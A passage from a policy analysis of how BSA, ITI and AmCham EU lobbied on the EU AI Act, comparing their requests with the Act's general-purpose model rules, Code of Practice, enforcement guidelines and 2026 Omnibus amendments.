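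BSA and ITI had opposed this kind of criterion. Its advantage is that a provider can estimate the figure before release, when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the threshold, but it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold as technology develops. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

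| Request | Made by | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Leave GPAI out, or return to the 2021 text | BSA and AmCham EU, 2022 | Failed |
| Regulate GPAI only in high-risk uses | All three, September 2023 | Failed |
| Avoid "high impact" criteria without a clear link to risk | BSA and ITI, November 2023 | Largely failed, though providers can contest the classification |
| Add no copyright duties | BSA and ITI, November 2023 | Failed |
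| Protect open-source AI | BSA, 2022; all three, September 2023 | Partly met |
| Create a formal way to share model information | BSA and ITI, November 2023 | Largely met |
| Let industry and other experts help work out the details | BSA and ITI, November 2023 | Met through a code of practice |

The Act exempts providers of freely licensed open-source models from both documentation duties in Article 53, except for models with systemic risk. It relies on the existing opt-out for copyright holders, as the associations wanted, but also requires all providers, including open-source ones, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

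The information duty is close to what BSA and ITI requested, but it benefits companies that build AI systems, not the deployers that use them. It is weak evidence of the associations' influence, because the French draft had included a similar duty 18 months before their statement. If industry contributed the idea, the New Statesman's account suggests it came from Google, acting on its own behalf.

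### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a consultation to prepare the code, with a deadline of 10 September. On 8 August BSA, ITI, AmCham EU and eight other associations sent a *Joint Industry Request To Extend Deadline For Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024). They asked for at least two more weeks because the consultation fell in the summer recess and they needed time to coordinate with their members. The AI Office may have granted part of the extension, since the Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation* (2024) is dated 17 September, a week after the original deadline.

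Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code over several rounds, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders. BSA sent comments on the third draft in March 2025. In May, BSA, ITI and eight other associations signed *Putting Simplification into Action*, again without AmCham EU. They complained that the draft went beyond the Act by requiring third parties to take part in risk assessments, by imposing complex reporting requirements and by including some of its copyright measures. They also said it was unclear how the draft would affect companies further down the supply chain. Unlike the 2022 request, the paper accepted that the EU would regulate models and focused on how much work that would involve.

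Others thought the drafters were listening to industry too much. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of drafting. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, several members of Parliament complained after publication that most model providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not. They also objected to late cuts to public transparency provisions. These complaints concern model providers, some of which belong to BSA or ITI, and not the associations themselves.

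The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Code kept outside evaluation of those models as the default but allowed exceptions, such as when a provider has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Providers need to give authorities their documentation only after a request that states its legal basis.

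BSA (2025) welcomed the Code's greater flexibility, its protection of trade secrets and its closer fit with the Act, and said the drafters had partly addressed some of its concerns. It still found other provisions worrying and asked for more time. BSA wrote that the Code would become "binding" in less than a month, but only the Act's own duties took effect then, and the Code remained voluntary. CCIA Europe was more hostile and argued that signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign. Stieffatre noticed the same difference in tone in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*.

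ITI took no clear position on the Code. Its policy director, Marco Leto Barone, said companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable, and he asked the Commission for clear guidelines and enough time to comply.

### Guidelines and enforcement

The Commission adopted those guidelines on 18 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), only 15 days before the duties began to apply. They set an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations for classifying models that generate text, speech, images or video as general-purpose. BSA (2025) called using such a threshold legally uncertain and unstable because the Commission would have to keep updating it. BSA was particularly concerned about companies that adapt models for narrow business purposes.

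Companies that integrate other firms' models did better under the guidelines than BSA's criticism implies. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Routine fine-tuning takes far less, so most integrators avoid the provider's duties, even though the guidelines did not adopt the qualitative test that BSA had requested in April 2025.

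BSA also complained that companies had no grace period. The duties did apply without one, and many companies had only two weeks to find out whether the rules covered them. But the AI Office could not enforce the duties for another year, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

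The Commission had drafted rules on how it would use its enforcement powers to evaluate models, and in April 2026 BSA (2026) objected to the access they allowed. It asked the Commission to remove both the access to source code and model weights (the learned values that make up a trained model) and the power to modify the state of a system during an evaluation. It pointed out that the Code, by contrast, allows outside evaluators to work through an API or in a secure environment. Some of BSA's members, including OpenAI, develop general-purpose AI models.

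The security argument about model weights has some force, since anyone who obtains a copy can run the model and retrain it for other purposes. BSA's case for deleting source code from the detailed rules is weaker. Article 92 of the Act, which BSA quotes, expressly lets the Commission request source code, and the deletion would not remove that power.

BSA's most reasonable objection was to a provision allowing the Commission to make providers switch off the logs that record the Commission's access. Without these logs, a provider could not check whether evaluators had used its code or weights only for the stated purpose. But a provider with full logs could see how the Commission tests models and prepare for the next evaluation. BSA proposed a logging procedure that both sides would agree on in advance.

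Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information, gain access to models, order providers to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AmCham EU's *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act* (2026) urged legislators to agree quickly on the AI Omnibus, which did not change when these powers took effect.

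BSA had also asked the European Commission to hold a structured dialogue with a provider before demanding access to its model. The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". That is close to what BSA wanted, but the AI Office can still use its formal powers when it considers dialogue insufficient.

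## Which uses are high-risk, and the 2026 amendments

The Commission, Parliament and all three associations said they wanted a "risk-based" law, so the phrase alone doesn't distinguish their positions. BSA and AmCham EU used it to mean that high-risk duties should apply only where a particular use of AI could do real harm, and that companies should be able to meet them. ITI endorsed the general idea in the September 2023 joint statement, but its position on the high-risk rules is clearest in a joint statement from April 2026.

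### Scenarios instead of sectors

In 2021 BSA said the Act should regulate high-risk scenarios rather than sectors, and that some entries in Annex III were too broad. Its main example was the employment entry, which included AI for "task allocation". Read literally, the entry covered software that routes phone calls to staff, which BSA said posed no risk to health or fundamental rights. The seller of such software would have had the same duties as the seller of a tool that rejects job applicants.

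Software that sends each call to the next free employee is indeed harmless. But BSA also mentioned "predictive behavioral routing", which typically uses data about callers and employees to match them. If such software keeps sending the most profitable calls to the same people, it can affect their colleagues' bonuses and performance reviews. The final Act covers task allocation only when it is based on individual behaviour or personal traits. BSA therefore got a narrower entry, which excludes simple call routing but probably still covers predictive behavioral routing.

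BSA also asked legislators to check the whole list against the proposal's criteria for adding uses later. It wanted a guiding criterion to be whether a system had already caused harm. Past harm is good evidence of risk, but relying on it too heavily would leave new uses unregulated until they had hurt someone. BSA also wanted companies to have time to adapt if the Commission extended the list.

Both associations also wanted a narrower definition of AI, because the 2021 definition could have included ordinary software. AmCham EU asked legislators to follow the OECD's definition, and the final Act largely does.

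### AmCham EU's two-part test

In section 3 of its 2022 paper, AmCham EU proposed a general test instead of changes to individual entries. An Annex III system would be high-risk only if it met two criteria:

1. It makes decisions or takes actions autonomously, or significantly influences them.
2. Those decisions or actions involve actual risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

AmCham EU argued that a broader category would discourage harmless uses of AI and give authorities too many systems to supervise. In recruitment, for example, one program might convert CVs to a standard format while another ranks the applicants, and only the ranking has much influence on who gets the job.

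Article 6(3) of the final Act makes a similar distinction. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless there is proper human review
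- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The CV converter is probably exempt under Article 6(3) because it performs a narrow procedural task. The ranking tool is not exempt, because the article never exempts a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their likely performance at work.

Under AmCham EU's wording, a system would be high-risk only if it met both criteria, whereas under the Act a listed system is high-risk unless its provider concludes that the exemption applies, documents the reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The resemblance between the two tests is not good evidence that AmCham EU influenced the Act. AmCham EU wanted its test added to Article 6(3), a paragraph that the 2021 proposal did not contain, so legislators were evidently already working on this part of the text.

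### Data, oversight and self-assessment

BSA's other main complaint in 2021 was that nobody could meet some of the requirements. The proposal required data sets to be "free of errors and complete" and human overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. BSA wanted the law to require a process instead. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, cannot guarantee that every record in its training data is correct, but it can check samples, correct mistakes and document what it did. However, a company can follow such a process and still sell a biased tool.

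BSA also questioned whether rules designed for product safety would protect fundamental rights, since harm to rights depends more on how customers use a system. AmCham EU was less critical. In section 4 of its paper, it called the requirements "on the whole sensible" but said some were too detailed or unrealistic, and it asked for wording general enough for standards bodies to fill in the details.

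Legislators did soften the wording. The final Act requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible", and overseers to understand a system "properly" instead of "fully". It also specifies that providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. BSA had asked for this because the proposal did not specify which risks counted, so a company might have thought it had to include financial risks or project delays. These changes closely match what BSA wanted, but AmCham EU's paper shows that members of Parliament and the Council were already proposing more realistic requirements in 2022.

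Both associations supported the Commission's plan to let most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Some members of Parliament wanted outside assessment for every use on the list. In section 6, AmCham EU replied that this would delay products and that assessment organisations would struggle with such a wide variety of systems.

The final Act kept self-assessment for most of Annex III. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that only biometric systems on that list can need an outside assessor. It also notes delays in setting up national assessment frameworks, which gives some support to AmCham EU's concern about capacity. But a shortage of assessors is a better reason to phase in outside checks than to drop them, since a provider has a financial interest in finding that its own product complies.

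### The April 2026 requests

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 postponed the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available, as MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. It also set final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Standards matter because a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

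BSA liked the Commission's proposal but not how Parliament and the Council amended it. On 18 March, BSA's *EU AI Simplification Risks Missing the Mark* (2026) warned of a missed opportunity. Two weeks later, BSA's *Europe's AI Omnibus* (2026) accused the two institutions of diluting or reversing several of the Commission's main changes.

On 10 April, 15 associations, including BSA, ITI and AmCham EU, set out their requests in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also supported a ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material, which became the Act's ninth ban.

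Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but a disagreement over the product laws in Annex I delayed them (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started.

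| Request in April 2026 | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates for the high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Met |
| Move every law in Section A of Annex I to Section B | Only machinery moves, and 11 entries stay in Section A | Partly met |
| Give existing generative AI systems 12 months to start marking their output | Four months, until 2 December 2026 | Failed |
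| Give new systems a grace period too | None for systems released from 2 August 2026 | Failed |
| Extend the grace period to the labelling duties in Article 50(4), such as disclosing deepfakes | No extension | Failed |
| Exempt systems judged not high-risk from registration | Registration stays, with less information required | Mostly failed |

The fixed dates are the associations' clearest success, though Parliament and the Council had both adopted the idea before the joint statement. Companies can now plan around a known date, and they get the longest delay the Commission had proposed even if the standards are ready sooner. But if the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them.

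The Annex I request concerned AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, manufacturers must comply with both the AI Act and the product law. For those in Section B, such as cars, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes similar requirements into the product law. The associations wanted to move all of Section A to Section B to avoid duplication. For the laws that stay in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product rules protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act.

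It is unclear how much duplication this will remove. In a statement in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadline because it feared that a process meant to handle overlaps as they arise would become a one-time exercise.

The associations got a shorter grace period for labelling than the six months the Commission had proposed, though longer than the three Parliament wanted. They had argued that companies could not prepare properly while the code of practice and official guidance were unfinished. This was a good argument for new systems as well as old ones, since both depended on the same guidance. But an image generator already on the market in July 2026 had until December to mark its output, while one released in August had to do so immediately.

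Registration matters because Article 6(3) lets providers decide for themselves that a listed system is not high-risk. The associations considered it disproportionate to register systems that the Act treats as low-risk. But a provider may be wrong, and without a register the authorities might not know that the system exists. The adopted text keeps the register but no longer requires providers to include a summary of their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. Authorities can still request the full assessment. The public will see which exemption a provider relied on, but not the provider's reasons.

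### BSA's verdict on the deal

On the day of the agreement, BSA said it was disappointed. In BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026), policy director Hadrien Valembois recognised only two true simplifications: the delay for high-risk systems and the "exemption" for machinery. BSA said the EU should go further in its next review of digital legislation, the Digital Fitness Check. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo also found the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had mainly gained time.

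Calling the change for machinery an "exemption" overstates it, because the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules and apply by August 2028. The maker of a factory robot will follow one law instead of two, but the robot's AI will need a similar level of safety.

BSA's count also omits some changes it had reason to welcome. In 2021 it called the definition of a "safety component" a source of uncertainty. The Omnibus clarifies that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also relaxes the duty to train staff in using AI, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. Several other measures reduce paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, which helps few of BSA's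 larger members.

The rules on testing for bias are harder to classify. To find out whether a recruitment tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. In 2021, BSA asked for an explicit legal basis for such testing. The 2024 Act gave one to providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus extends it to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, so a bank that buys a recruitment tool could also test it this way. But the processing must be "strictly necessary", other data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the company must delete the sensitive data afterwards. BSA complained in April that Parliament and the Council had confined the permission to the narrowest circumstances. The permission may be narrower than the Commission proposed, but it is still broader than in the 2024 Act.

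BSA had also opposed Parliament's additions to Article 25, which specify how the original provider must help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one. Legislators kept the additions and introduced fines for providers that fail to give the required help. This duty means extra paperwork for software suppliers, but it may be the most useful simplification in the law for their customers, who have to prove that a system built by someone else complies.

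### Objections to the delay

Civil society groups opposed the Omnibus for the opposite reason, arguing that simplification would weaken protection. They included European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and BEUC, which represents consumer associations. Legislators maintained that the changes would not weaken protection.

The delay alone makes that claim hard to accept. Job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for safeguards that should have applied from August 2026. Some may wait much longer because the high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider significantly changes the design. Under the Omnibus, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years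 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Software companies update their products often, and a significant design change would end this protection. A provider whose old version is exempt therefore has a reason to avoid major changes, including some that would make the system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Belgium supported the deal but told the Council that it regretted the grace period for marking AI-generated content. It said deepfakes raised issues of protection and transparency that could not be left unaddressed without considerable risk.

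The associations answered in their joint statement that fixed deadlines and fewer overlapping rules would give companies the legal certainty they need while preserving high safety standards. Legislators added that applying the duties without standards or functioning national authorities would greatly increase costs. The legislators' argument is a convincing reason to postpone technical requirements such as accuracy and robustness, which are hard to meet without agreed methods of measurement. The Omnibus also postponed an employer's duty to tell applicants that AI is helping to assess them, but the argument is less convincing there because that duty needs no technical standard.

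### The draft guidelines on classification

The delay gives companies more time to work out whether their systems are high-risk, and the Commission published draft guidance on that question on 19 May. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover both routes into the category and give examples of systems that do and do not belong in it. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the general principles section of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The guidelines will still affect what companies do. In *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG advised most businesses to use even the draft as a roadmap.

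In July, BSA (2026) asked for clearer guidance on general-purpose systems, safety components and the uses in Annex III. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), published in September, was much sharper in tone. BSA objected that the draft guidelines would make an AI system high-risk if another company combined it with a high-risk tool, and that they treated general-purpose systems as high-risk unless their providers prevented every potential high-risk use.

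If BSA has read the draft correctly, its first objection is strong. Suppose a software firm builds another company's translation tool into a product that ranks job applicants. The software firm is already the provider of that product. Treating the translation tool as high-risk too would give the tool's supplier duties for a use it did not choose.

The second objection returns to a concern BSA raised in 2021 about high-risk duties for developers of general tools. The Commission has a reason to be strict, since a provider could otherwise avoid those duties by advertising a tool as suitable for everything while expecting employers to use it for recruitment. But a rule that covered every use the provider had failed to prevent would go well beyond that case and make the intended purpose much less important than it is in the Act.

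The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026 (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026). The Commission is also preparing a template for the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some deployers must carry out from December 2027. Companies and others can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).
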